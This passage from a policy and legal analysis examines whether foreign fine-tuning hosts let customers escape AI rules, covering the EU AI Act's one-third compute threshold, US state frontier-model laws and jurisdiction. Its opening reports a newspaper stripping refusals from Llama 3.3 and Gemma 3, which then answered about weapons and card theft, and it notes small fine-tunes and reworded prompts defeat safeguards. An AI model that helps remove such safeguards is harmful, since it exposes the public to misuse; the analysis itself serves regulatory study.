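The Financial Times also used the tool to remove the guardrails from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, with no specialist hardware and no hosted service. In tests with Alice, an AI safety group, altered models responded to prompts about biological weapons, malware and child exploitation. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about a chemical attack on a crowded indoor space and wrote code for stealing credit card details.

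This was a journalistic demonstration, without the controls or the number of trials in TamperBench. It is stronger evidence that the refusals were gone than that the answers were dangerous. One question the altered Llama model answered was about the lethal dose of a poison, the sort of figure found in a toxicology reference book. The demonstration matters for Premise 2, though, because the newspaper needed so little to carry it out. Kawin Ethayarajh, who researches AI at the University of Chicago, told the Financial Times that stripping out safety features used to take a more informed and persistent person and is now much easier for the average one.

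### If the foreign host did not exist

Suppose that every foreign fine-tuning service closed tomorrow. Some customers would hardly notice.

Someone who wants a small or medium-sized model to answer harmful requests, and has no other special needs, can download an altered model for free. In Chan and colleagues' terms, a foreign host matters only to people whose gain from misuse lies between c′, the burden of using the host, and c, the burden of the best alternative. Free downloads have brought c down close to the cost of an internet connection and a decent computer. Using a host means opening an account, preparing data and paying, so c′ may well be higher than c, in which case nobody's gain lies between the two.

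A host might be more useful to a customer with specialized needs. For example, a fraudster who wanted a model to imitate one bank's letters, in a language the model handled badly, would not find such a model ready to download. Making one takes training data and some skill, and a host supplies some of the skill. A domestic host could do the same, so a foreign host adds something only if domestic hosts would refuse the job or the customer fears the records they keep.

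Hosts probably make the biggest difference to customers who are not trying to remove a model's safety training. A clinic or a law firm with no machine-learning staff might never fine-tune a model if no one sold the service. Some will weaken the safety training by accident, a few of them on machines abroad, but they are not evading their country's rules.

The size of the model also matters, because large models do not fit on ordinary computers. The memory that the weights fill is easy to work out:

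memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits. Rounding the weights to 4 bits saves three quarters of the space, usually with some loss of quality. AI calculations run fastest on accelerators, specialised chips with their own memory, and 80 gigabytes is a common size for the powerful ones. For four sizes of model, the sum comes out as follows:

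| Model | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | 80-gigabyte accelerators needed at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion weights (Qwen3.5 9B) | 18 GB | 4.5 GB | 1 |
| 70 billion weights (Llama 3.3) | 140 GB | 35 GB | 1 |
| 235 billion weights (Qwen3-235B) | 470 GB | about 118 GB | 2 |
| 1 trillion weights | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | 7 |

A laptop can hold the smallest of these models, and a well-equipped personal computer can hold Llama 3.3, the model in the Financial Times test, at 4 bits per weight. Even when compressed, a model with a trillion weights needs slightly more than the 480 gigabytes of memory on six accelerators.

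Inkling, a real model of about this size, needs 2 terabytes of accelerator memory at 16 bits and 600 gigabytes at 4 bits, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*. The 4-bit figure is higher than a simple calculation suggests, presumably because a compressed model keeps some of its numbers at higher precision and needs working space when it runs. Training takes more memory than running the model, though LoRA keeps the increase small.

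Downloading the largest open-weight models is not enough to use them, because few individuals own the eight accelerators required. But someone who can't do the work at home doesn't necessarily need a foreign fine-tuning service, for two reasons.

People can rent a server instead of using a fine-tuning host. Servers commonly have eight accelerators, and eight with 80 gigabytes of memory each provide 640 gigabytes, just enough for Inkling at 4 bits. Newer accelerators have more memory, so the number needed is falling. Someone who rents such a server by the hour has to set up the software and run the training themselves, so a host would save them skill and time more than hardware. The company renting out the server also sees less of what the customer is doing than a host, which receives the training data and runs the job.

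The other is that once somebody with the right equipment has altered a very large model and published the weights, nobody else needs to repeat the training. Other people still need a computer that can run the model. Hugging Face points to more heavily compressed versions of Inkling that people can run locally, but anyone who wants the model at full quality needs the 2 terabytes. With the largest models, then, the foreign service that adds most may be one that runs an already altered model for its users. A law about fine-tuning services could fail to cover that service, because it might never fine-tune anything for a customer.

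### The gap between open and closed models

Downloadable models are a good substitute for hosted services only if they are capable enough. If the best closed models were much more capable, a customer might put up with a lot of trouble to have one fine-tuned.

Open models are fairly close behind the leading closed ones. They have historically caught up within 6 to 12 months, according to The Irish Times, though no single estimate fits every task. At that pace, the best open-weight models should now be about as good as the best closed models of December 2025 to June 2026. The versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 that OpenAI is retiring date from between July 2024 and April 2025, so a customer who fine-tuned one before the January deadline would probably end up with a weaker model than the best ones available for download.

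The case of Google's service is less clear, since Gemini 3.8 Flash is much more recent. But Google does not sell fine-tuning for all its models. It describes several Gemini 4 models as frontier models, meaning they are among the most capable in existence, and its release notes for October and November 2026 do not announce fine-tuning for any of them. The gap that matters to a customer is between the best model they can download and the best closed model they can fine-tune, which is smaller than the gap between the best open and closed models overall.

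Hosts do not necessarily offer the strongest open-weight models. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Thinking Machines' description of its model Inkling as "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed". The company recommends it as a base for customisation.

The gap between closed and open-weight models could widen. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns in which rivals use networks of fraudulent accounts to collect its models' answers and train their own models on them. The company says that overseas laboratories have used this method extensively to keep pace with American ones, and that new defences have cut the data taken by around 90 to 99%. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and based the figure on early evidence. But if the defences hold and copying has mattered as much as the company believes, open-weight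 models from those laboratories may improve more slowly, which would make fine-tuned closed models more attractive.

A wider gap would not help a host in a country without rules very much, however, because it cannot get the weights of the closed models that everyone would want. It can offer only models that its customers could download themselves. Its business depends on the smaller group of people who want a very large open-weight model but have neither the equipment nor the skill to handle it.

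People can also get harmful answers from closed models without fine-tuning. WNYC reports that users have turned a chatbot's "no" into a "yes" by wording the request cleverly, and that people have used popular chatbots to plan mass violence despite the guardrails. These methods are less dependable than a model with no refusals, and a developer can respond to them. But customers could use them without a host, which further reduces what the host adds.

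### What a wrongdoer gives up by using a host

The burden c′ includes the risk of getting caught as well as money, skill and equipment. That risk is usually higher for a customer of a hosted service than for someone who downloads a model.

A person who alters a model on a private computer leaves no record with anyone else, except perhaps of the download. A host normally has the customer's account details, payment record and training data. If the customer wants to remove refusals, that data may well consist of harmful requests paired with helpful answers, which would be hard to explain to the police. If the model stays on the host's machines, the host can also watch how the customer uses it. The Combating Terrorism Center commentary similarly contrasts open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers can restrict or withdraw them and see who is using them and for what.

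Records can be incomplete or point to the wrong person. Anthropic reports in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) that people have misused its models with credentials stolen from business customers, and that such thefts are difficult to detect without monitoring traffic. Many businesses do not want a supplier to keep their data, so Anthropic is introducing a system that stores the data needed to detect misuse in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls. When customers use a model through a reseller, the company that runs the model may know the reseller but not the user. On 11 November 2026, Google Cloud made generally available a set of labels that let resellers attach an anonymous identifier to each user's requests. Google can then trace a violation to one user without acting against everyone who shares the account.

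These measures apply more to the use of models than to training jobs, and they come from large companies with reputations to protect. A foreign host that wanted shady customers might keep few records, and police have more trouble obtaining even good records from another country. But a customer who chooses a host because it keeps no records has to take the host's word for that and give incriminating data to a stranger. Downloading an altered model doesn't require that trust, which gives a cautious wrongdoer with a suitable computer a strong reason to avoid all hosts, foreign or domestic.

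The trade-off changes when a model is too large for customers to run on their own hardware. They have to use another company's machines, and can choose only which company keeps the records. A host abroad may then look safer to them than one in their own country. Premise 2 is most plausible in this case.

With no cases to study, it is harder to judge how often customers hire a foreign host to escape a safety rule at home. The Financial Times found thousands of altered models and millions of claimed downloads, but it reported no customer who had done this. Its article cannot show that nobody has, because the newspaper was not surveying customers of fine-tuning services, and a customer who did it quietly would be hard to find. The download figures are evidence of a large informal channel of the kind Gomes predicted, not of customers moving to foreign hosts, and many of the people using that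 channel may have no rule to escape.

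## When the law treats a fine-tuned model as someone's responsibility

A customer has a rule to escape only if the law at home places demands on people who fine-tune models. Three kinds of rule could apply. Developer duties require those who build very large models to document them, assess their dangers or report accidents. Product bans forbid AI systems that do particular things, regardless of their size or who built them. Access controls limit who may obtain a model or use a service.

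Developers' legal duties are poorly suited to fine-tuning. Lawmakers wanted to reach a few companies with enormous training budgets, so they identified the models of concern mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train them. But fine-tuning can greatly change a model's behaviour with very little compute.

### The European one-third threshold

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model. This is the person or company that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Providers must keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

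The Act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale dangers specific to the most advanced models. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

The Act does not specify when someone who changes another company's model becomes a provider. The European Commission addressed this in July 2025 in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. Under the guidelines, a downstream modifier is someone other than the original developer who changes a general-purpose model. The modifier becomes the provider of the changed model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats a modification as an indication of such a change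 if it used more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

A worked example shows how high this is. Engineers commonly estimate training compute with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

For each token of training text, the computer performs about two operations per weight to run the model and about four more to work out how the weights should change. A model with 70 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore took

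6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A third of that, the threshold, is 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If a customer retrains all the weights on 10 million tokens, the equivalent of several dozen long books, the training takes 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is 1/500,000 of the threshold. LoRA would use even less.

The number of weights appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. A customer who retrains the whole model therefore crosses the threshold only by using more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did, which in this case means more than 5 trillion. Fine-tuning on ten examples removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. At 500 tokens per example, one pass through a dataset of that size would use 5,000 tokens, a billionth of the threshold.

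If a modifier does not know how much compute the original developer used and cannot estimate it, the guidelines set a fixed figure to use instead. For a model with systemic risk, this is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the Act. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10²³ FLOP, the level in the guidelines above which the Commission normally considers a model that generates language to be general-purpose. For a model with 70 billion weights, the figures are as follows.

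| Original model | Threshold for the modification | Training tokens needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute known to be 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 trillion |
| Compute unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²² FLOP | about 79 billion |
| Compute unknown, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | about 7.9 trillion |

For a model without systemic risk, a modifier who doesn't know the real figure can face a much lower threshold. The substitute threshold here is about 63 times lower than the one for a modifier who knows the figure, but the job on 10 million tokens is still about 8,000 times too small to reach it.

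The Commission concedes that few modifications may currently meet its criterion, which it calls primarily forward-looking. It chose a relative threshold so that people who adapt small models would not face a stricter test than people who adapt large ones.

### How firm the threshold is

The guidelines set out how the Commission will enforce the Act, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The final text also calls the one-third figure an "indicative criterion" rather than a rule, as the law firm comparison in Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes. The underlying test is whether the change is significant, and a lawyer could argue that a very capable model presents a significantly different systemic risk once it stops refusing questions about weapons.

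The rest of the Commission's material makes that argument look weak. When the Commission defined general-purpose models, it made exceptions for narrow models above the compute threshold and unusually general ones below it, but it made none for small modifications with large effects. In its answers to common questions, it treats one third as the dividing line and expects most fine-tuning to fall below it. A customer who removes refusals with a small dataset is therefore unlikely to become a provider, although a court could decide otherwise.

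A fine-tuner that crossed the threshold would also have only limited duties if the original model had no systemic risk. As the new provider, it would have to document only the modification, and its copyright policy and data summary would have to cover only the new training data. None of these duties requires the model to refuse harmful requests. The new provider would have to assess and reduce danger only if the original model had systemic risk, in which case the Commission presumes that the modified model has it too.

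### Whose modification it is

A downstream modifier has to be independent of the original provider. Independence is easy to establish when a company downloads an open-weight model and trains it. It is harder to establish when a customer fine-tunes a closed model through the developer's own service, because the customer supplies the data and the developer does the training. A footnote in the guidelines leaves this to case-by-case assessment and says that control over the weights may be important.

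Developers of closed models keep the weights, so they may well count as the ones who modified their own models. The Commission regards everything a provider does to a model after the main pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk throughout. This duty has no minimum compute threshold, so a developer that fine-tuned such a model on ten examples for a customer would then remain responsible for the risks of the result.

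With an open-weight model, neither the host nor the customer is the original provider, and neither takes on a model provider's duties if the job stays below the threshold. According to *General-purpose AI models*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, businesses in this position are responsible only for the AI systems they build with the model. Fine-tuning on the same ten examples could therefore be the developer's responsibility if the base model is closed, but nobody's if it is open-weight.

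Above the threshold, the provider would more likely be the customer than the host. In one of the guidelines' examples, company A is the provider of a model that it has company B develop and then places on the market. A customer who keeps the model for private purposes might not be a provider at all, because placing a model on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity. But a model that a company uses only internally still counts as placed on the market if it is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects people's rights.

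Publishing the weights of a model with systemic risk does not exempt its developer from its duties. The Commission moves safety duties to those who make large modifications partly because, it argues, the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such changes will affect the risk. By the same reasoning, the original provider ought to foresee the effects of small changes, and the loss of refusals is among the most predictable. The guidelines do not state this, but it is the best argument within the Act for holding someone responsible for what cheap fine-tuning does to a powerful open-weight model.

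### How three American states count fine-tuning

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for developers of the largest models. The laws share a common template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They concern "catastrophic risk", such as the danger that a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon.

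All three define a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, general model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. That threshold is ten times the EU's figure for systemic risk and about 16 times the compute of the 70-billion-weight model in the example. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, another law firm's account, reports that only a handful of models exceed the threshold, with projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

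The operation count includes both the original training run and any later fine-tuning. Taken alone, this definition would cover very small jobs. Suppose a developer used 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model with a trillion weights, and a customer then fine-tunes all of them on 10 million tokens. The customer's job adds about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a millionth of the legal threshold of 10²⁶, but the resulting model is still a frontier model because its total exceeds the threshold.

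The duties, however, fall on a "frontier developer", which the states define separately. California's SB 53, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, defines a frontier developer as someone who trained or initiated the training of a frontier model "with respect to which the person ..." enough computing power to meet the threshold. The customer in the example initiated some training and the host carried it out, but neither used anything near 10²⁶ operations, so the natural reading is that neither is a frontier developer.

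The same wording appears in New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). If a developer trains a model with 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations and another company adds 2 × 10²⁴, the total passes the 10²⁶ threshold and the result is a frontier model. Oddly, the model appears to have no frontier developer, because neither company used that much on its own.

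The Illinois wording is less clear. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the text the governor signed, defines a frontier developer as a person who trains a frontier model, or initiates its training, "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" for such a model. It omits the phrase "the person has used." Since those specifications count the original training run, someone could argue that anyone who trains a frontier model further is a frontier developer, however small the job. The engrossed wording alone does not rule out that reading, but a court would probably hesitate to adopt it, because the bill's heavier duties are plainly meant for large companies and Davis Wright Tremaine finds that the enacted definitions closely follow those of the other two states.

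Even a small fine-tuner that did qualify as a frontier developer would have few duties under New York's law. An ordinary frontier developer has to publish a short report covering details such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. It also has to avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Only "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and only they face the Act's civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation.

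Under an earlier California bill, a new state body would have set a separate compute threshold for models created by fine-tuning a covered model, according to a State Assembly analysis. The bill's definition of a "post-training modification" also expressly included removing safeguards against hazardous misuse. SB 53's definitions contain neither provision.

### The ban on nudification apps

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's newest product ban has prohibited AI systems that make sexual or intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The Commission had not proposed the ban. The EU's member governments and the European Parliament each added a version during the 2026 negotiations over amendments to the AI Act, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been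 published*.

*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reproduces the ban's conditions, none of which mentions compute. A provider breaks the ban if the system's intended purpose is to make the banned material. A provider also breaks it if the material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, obtainable without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable safeguards that reliably prevent it. A deployer, roughly a professional user, breaks the ban only by using a system to make the material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

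If someone fine-tunes an open-weight image model to undress people in photographs and sells the result as an app in the EU, the fine-tuning may be millions of times too small to make them the provider of a new general-purpose model. The ban on such apps still applies, because the app's purpose is enough to trigger it.

The ban applies less clearly to someone who publishes only the altered weights, because it covers AI systems, which the Act distinguishes from models. A system is what people interact with, while a model is a mathematical component inside it. A person who uploaded only a file of weights could argue that it was not yet a system, but that argument would not protect a business that used the file to make the forbidden images.

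The original developer's responsibility under this ban depends on what counts as "significant technical modification", which the ban's wording does not settle. If a few minutes of fine-tuning counts, a developer who publishes an image model that behaves properly is not responsible under the ban for what others turn it into. If it does not, the developer may need safeguards that survive fine-tuning, which would be a heavy burden on anyone who publishes weights.

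The Act's provisions on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, also depend on what a system does. A company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it gives a high-risk purpose to a system that didn't have one. It also becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a system that was already high-risk, in a way that the original assessment did not cover and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. Fine-tuning can do either, regardless of how much compute it uses.

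Product rules like these avoid the need to measure how much a model was modified, but they cover only the harms that lawmakers have listed. A chatbot that no longer refuses requests about biological weapons does not make the images that the nudification ban forbids, and it may never be used for a high-risk purpose such as screening job applicants, so neither set of rules would stop someone who wants such a chatbot.

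### Controls on access

An access control would apply before any training took place. A government might require hosts to check who their customers are, or forbid developers from giving certain weights to certain people. The amount of fine-tuning would then be irrelevant, because a customer not entitled to the model would break the rule, or cause the host to break it, just by obtaining the model.

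Neither the EU's rules for general-purpose models nor the three state laws discussed here impose a general duty on hosts to vet people who order fine-tuning. New York requires large frontier developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer, but this requirement no longer helps once a developer releases the weights.

Under the EU AI Act, providers of models without systemic risk can avoid the Act's documentation duties if they publish the weights under a free and open-source licence. To qualify, they must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. The Commission allows them to verify users for safety reasons, but not in a way that discriminates unfairly, for example by country of origin. It also accepts proportionate licence terms that restrict dangerous uses. A developer that withholds its weights from particular countries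 could therefore lose the exemption.

### Hacker and Holweg's alternative

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, argue that compute alone is the wrong measure. They wrote about the Commission's April 2025 draft, but the final guidelines kept the one-third figure, so most of their criticism still applies. Their central example is an organisation that fine-tunes a model with systemic risk on hate speech. If only original developers have duties, nobody has to test the resulting hateful chatbot, because the organisation is not a provider and the original developer did not do the fine-tuning and may not know about it.

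They compare three ways of deciding when a modification is substantial. A regulator could presume that every fine-tuning job is substantial until tests show that the model's risks have not materially changed. This fits the technical evidence that small datasets can have large effects, but it would force many small companies to run tests they lack the staff for. Alternatively, a regulator could presume that small jobs are harmless, as the Commission does. This is clear and cheap, but it misses the small jobs that cause harm.

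Hacker and Holweg propose a "compute and consequence scanning" test. It keeps the one-third compute threshold, above which a modifier is normally a provider. A modifier below the threshold must assess what the change could do, using a simplified version of an engineering method for ranking possible failures by severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. If the scan finds major risks, the modifier becomes a provider regardless of how much compute it used. A firm that fine-tunes a model on well-chosen industrial data would usually take on no new duties, but one that uses hate speech or badly biased data would.

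The test also covers changes that involve no training, such as when a company connects a model to documents that the model consults when answering. This would rarely matter for an ordinary company archive, but connecting the files of a nuclear regulator might make the company a provider. A compute threshold cannot distinguish between the two cases because neither uses any training compute.

Hacker and Holweg want a modifier's duties to depend on the degree of danger as well. Under their proposal, a modifier who creates an ordinary risk, such as false accusations against a named person, would take on the documentation duties. Only a modifier who affects systemic risk would have to carry out the Act's safety evaluations.

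This proposal better describes what makes a modification dangerous, but it relies on the modifier to report the danger. Someone who fine-tunes a model to remove its refusals knows the consequences and will not volunteer for regulation. The proposal would still give a regulator grounds to act once it found such a person, which the one-third threshold does not. It would deter anonymous individuals less than businesses with something to lose.

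The scan could also miss accidents, because it depends heavily on whether the training data look risky, and experiments have found that ordinary, harmless data can weaken a model's refusals too. A firm with such data could pass the scan honestly and still end up with a less safe model. Hacker and Holweg's separate recommendation on testing would deal with this better. They want the original developer to test the base model under standard conditions and the modifier to test the adapted model in the setting where people will use it. Keeping an unmodified copy of the base model would then help show whether the developer or the modifier was at fault.

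### The case for sparing small jobs

The Commission's main reason for a high threshold is that many European businesses adapt existing models rather than build their own. A spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* said that those making small modifications should not be unduly burdened. A law firm that teaches a model its house style, or a clinic that teaches it medical abbreviations, would gain little from preparing a regulatory file about it. If thousands of such firms had to prepare files, a regulator would also have difficulty picking out the dangerous models.

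A numerical threshold is also predictable. A company can do the calculation before it spends any money, whereas honest people can disagree about whether a risk is "major". Hacker and Holweg accept much of this argument, but they find a one-third threshold tolerable only if a consequence scan accompanies it.

The two kinds of mistake have unequal consequences, though. A low threshold would place a modest but certain burden on many harmless firms, while a high one leaves a few dangerous modifications without a responsible provider. The harm from those modifications depends on how capable the base model is. For a model with 9 billion weights, the Commission's choice seems sensible. It is harder to defend for the strongest open-weight models. For those, a rule could require a short test of refusals after fine-tuning without making every modifier a full provider. The guidelines leave room for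 such a rule, since the Commission has said its approach may change as technology and the market evolve.

A business below the one-third threshold has no provider duties for the model, but it can still be sued over harm the model causes. The guidelines do not apply to liability, and Hacker and Holweg argue that a company that substantially modifies a model can become its "manufacturer" under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which would make it liable for damage that defects cause. Ordinary negligence law may also apply.

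### What a fine-tuner gains by going abroad

Fine-tuners who have no developer duties at home gain little, as far as those duties are concerned, by going abroad. For example, a customer in Rotterdam might want to remove the refusals from an open-weight model with 70 billion weights. The job is far below the one-third threshold, so the customer does not become a provider, whether the host that does the work is Dutch or Indonesian. Somebody in California or New York who orders a small job on a frontier model is in much the same position.

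This weakens the argument about borders. Premise 3 is that the customer's country cannot bind a foreign host, but that makes no difference if the country has not tried to bind its own hosts and customers. Cheap fine-tuning does undermine the safety tests that developers run before release, but it undermines them just as much when the host is in the customer's own country.

The customer may still have a reason to go abroad if every host at home refuses the job under its own terms of service. In that case, the customer is avoiding company policy rather than national law. A government might reasonably care about this, especially if it was relying on companies to behave well voluntarily, but it could hardly complain that a foreign host had helped the customer evade its rules.

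Product bans give people a real reason to evade them, but training a model abroad is a poor way to do it. The nudification ban applies to placing a system on the EU market, putting it into service and using it, so an app's seller gains nothing from having a foreign host train the model if the customers are in Europe. Any gain would come from running the whole business abroad.

A foreign host could offer much more under access controls. If a country allowed only vetted laboratories to fine-tune a certain class of model, unvetted customers would have an obvious reason to use hosts in another country that served any paying customer. The argument about borders therefore applies best to access controls, which are largely missing from the European and state laws on large models.

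Stricter developer duties could give firms more reason to use fine-tuning hosts outside the EU. Under Hacker and Holweg's test, a firm whose planned job failed the consequence scan would have a duty that it might want to avoid by using such a host. This would work only if the duty did not apply once the finished model was brought back into the EU.

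## How far a country's rules reach a foreign service

Lawmakers can write a duty that still applies to a model after it comes back across the border, because states have broad authority to make rules (jurisdiction to prescribe). They have much narrower jurisdiction to enforce those rules. German police cannot search an office in Singapore, and a German regulator cannot take money from a bank account there, unless Singapore agrees. So where Premise 3 is true, the reason is usually weak enforcement, not a lack of authority to make the rule.

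### One fraud, five places

An invented case shows how the claims overlap. A customer in Germany wants a model that writes convincing fake letters from a Californian bank, to defraud the bank's customers, who live in California. The customer sends sample letters to a host in Singapore. The host trains a Chinese open-weight model on computers it rents in Malaysia, and the finished model no longer refuses to help with fraud.

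| Part of the job | Laws that could apply | Who can act without foreign help |
|---|---|---|
| Customer in Germany | German fraud law; the EU AI Act | Germany |
| Host in Singapore | Singapore's law; in some cases the EU AI Act | Singapore |
| Computers in Malaysia | Malaysian law; US export rules if the chips are advanced American ones | Malaysia |
| Chinese developer of the base model | Chinese law; the EU AI Act if the model is on the EU market | China |
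| Victims in California | California's criminal and civil law | California, but neither the customer nor the host is there |

Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers deployers (professional users) in the Union wherever their computers are, so a customer who sends the work to Malaysia is still covered. But the Act imposes few obligations on this customer. The job is far below the one-third threshold at which the customer would become the provider of a model. Article 2 also excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, so the training itself would probably fall outside the Act even if it took place in Munich. Fraud law is the better tool, and it applies to someone who commits fraud from Germany regardless of where the host trained the model.

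Whether the Act covers the host depends on what the host sells. Article 2 applies to foreign companies that place a model or a system on the EU market, and to foreign providers and deployers of AI systems whose output people use in the Union. If the host trains the model and hands over the weights, the output comes from the customer's system, and the customer is more likely to be the provider. If the host keeps the model and answers requests from Germany, the rule on output is much more likely to apply to the host.

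That rule has a drafting problem, which *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope* (2024) pointed out before the Act was final. The preamble refers to output that the foreign company intends for use in the Union, while the article itself requires only that the output be used there. A host that sells through resellers may not know where its users are. Courts use a preamble to interpret an article, not to override it, so such a host would be unwise to rely on its ignorance. It is also unclear where a letter is "used" if a model writes it for a person in Germany and someone in Sacramento reads it.

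Even if the Act covers the host, it may require little of the host. A model that writes letters is not a nudification app, and it doesn't obviously belong to any of the Act's high-risk categories. The host would have transparency duties, such as marking some AI-generated content, but it could comply with the Act and still sell the fraudster a model that never refuses.

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to services that generate text, images or other content for the public in mainland China. Article 2 expressly excludes companies and research bodies that develop or use the technology without offering such a service to the mainland public. A Chinese developer that runs a chatbot for people in Shanghai must obey the Measures for that service, but a host in Singapore does not become subject to them just by using the developer's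 published weights. On this wording, the Measures would not cover even a host in Shenzhen that sold fine-tuning only to foreigners, although other Chinese laws, such as those on cybersecurity and data, might still apply.

China does not regulate lightly at home. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) report in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that more than 700 generative models had completed the official filing process by the end of 2025. But the Measures protect the mainland public, much as the EU's Act protects people in the Union, and neither government has undertaken to protect people in California.

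California can prosecute the fraud, and its residents can sue over it, because the harm happened there. The customer is an obvious defendant, but the host is a harder one because American courts normally ask whether a defendant has itself directed some business at the state, and this host dealt only with someone in Germany.

However, the host might not escape a country's rules by keeping its computers elsewhere. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) describes a case in which Google argued that an Illinois privacy law did not apply because the disputed processing of photographs took place on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case. It gave more weight to the fact that Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them through an Illinois internet address.

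### A representative in the Union

Article 54 of the EU AI Act requires a foreign provider to appoint an authorised representative in the Union before it places a general-purpose model on the EU market, which makes the EU's authority easier to exercise in practice. The representative checks that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and met its other duties, and keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years. It must also cooperate with the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, which can contact the representative instead of the provider. The European Commission's *Article 22* page sets out a parallel requirement for foreign providers of high-risk systems.

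The duty to appoint a representative works best on companies that want to do business openly in Europe, because a provider that ignores the Act's other duties can ignore this one too. A representative who has reason to think the provider is breaking its obligations must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why. This alerts the regulator but leaves it without a local contact when it needs one.

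In the invented case, there may be no representative. The host doesn't need one for the model, because such a small job doesn't make it the model's provider. The Chinese developer doesn't need one if it qualifies for the Act's open-source exemption. Models with systemic risk don't qualify, so the developer of such a model must appoint a representative, but that representative answers for the developer's duties, not for what a host in Singapore does afterwards.

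### Avoidance, evasion and "avoision"

It is legal to avoid a rule by arranging one's affairs so that it does not apply, but illegal to evade the rule by breaking it and trying to escape the consequences. Yew and colleagues use the term "avoision" for disputed cases between the two, in which conduct complies with the letter of a law but goes against its purpose and brings an economic benefit.

In one example from Yew and colleagues, Chrysler designed a small vehicle in 2001 to count as a light truck, because American environmental rules were looser for light trucks than for passenger cars. But light trucks were subject to an import tax, so they say the company imported the vehicles as passenger cars and then removed the rear seats, which made them light trucks again.

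AI companies could do something similar with the EU's rule on output. A company might run its models outside the Union, have employees there read the results and make a decision, and send only the decision to Europe. It could then argue that nobody in Europe had used an AI system's output. If the employees approved whatever the model recommended, Europeans would bear much the same risk as if the company had sent the output itself. Yew and colleagues also suggest that companies may train models outside the EU because it is unsettled whether EU copyright law covers training there.

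The incentive is real, since they cite estimates that compliance can cost as much as €400,000 for some systems. But they had little documented behaviour to study in 2025, when much of the Act did not yet apply. Their list is a prediction of what a calculating company would do, supported by examples from other industries.

None of the three words fits most customers who go abroad to have a model's refusals removed. European law does not forbid removing them at home, so a European customer who hires a Singaporean host is not avoiding or evading any rule. Using the model for fraud afterwards is an ordinary crime, though the evidence may be harder to find when the host is abroad.

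An access control would change this, and its wording would determine whether ordering fine-tuning from abroad was avoision or illegal. If Germany forbade hosts in Germany to fine-tune powerful models for unvetted customers, an unvetted customer who used a host in Singapore would be engaging in avoision, because the order would break no law but would defeat the rule's purpose. If Germany forbade anyone in Germany to buy such fine-tuning without vetting, wherever the host was, the same order would be illegal.

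Lawmakers can therefore turn avoision into evasion by putting a duty on the customer as well as the host. This weakens Premise 3 considerably, because a country does not have to bind the foreign host if it can bind the customer. It would still have to catch customers who break the rule, and a small upload to Singapore is hard to notice. The threat of punishment would matter more to a company with auditors and employees who might report it than to someone working alone.

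### The directive of 12 June 2026

A government has much more power over a host on its own territory. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department about its two most capable models at the time, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), explains that the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring the models to any foreign person anywhere in the world. The requirement also covered foreigners who worked for Anthropic in the United States.

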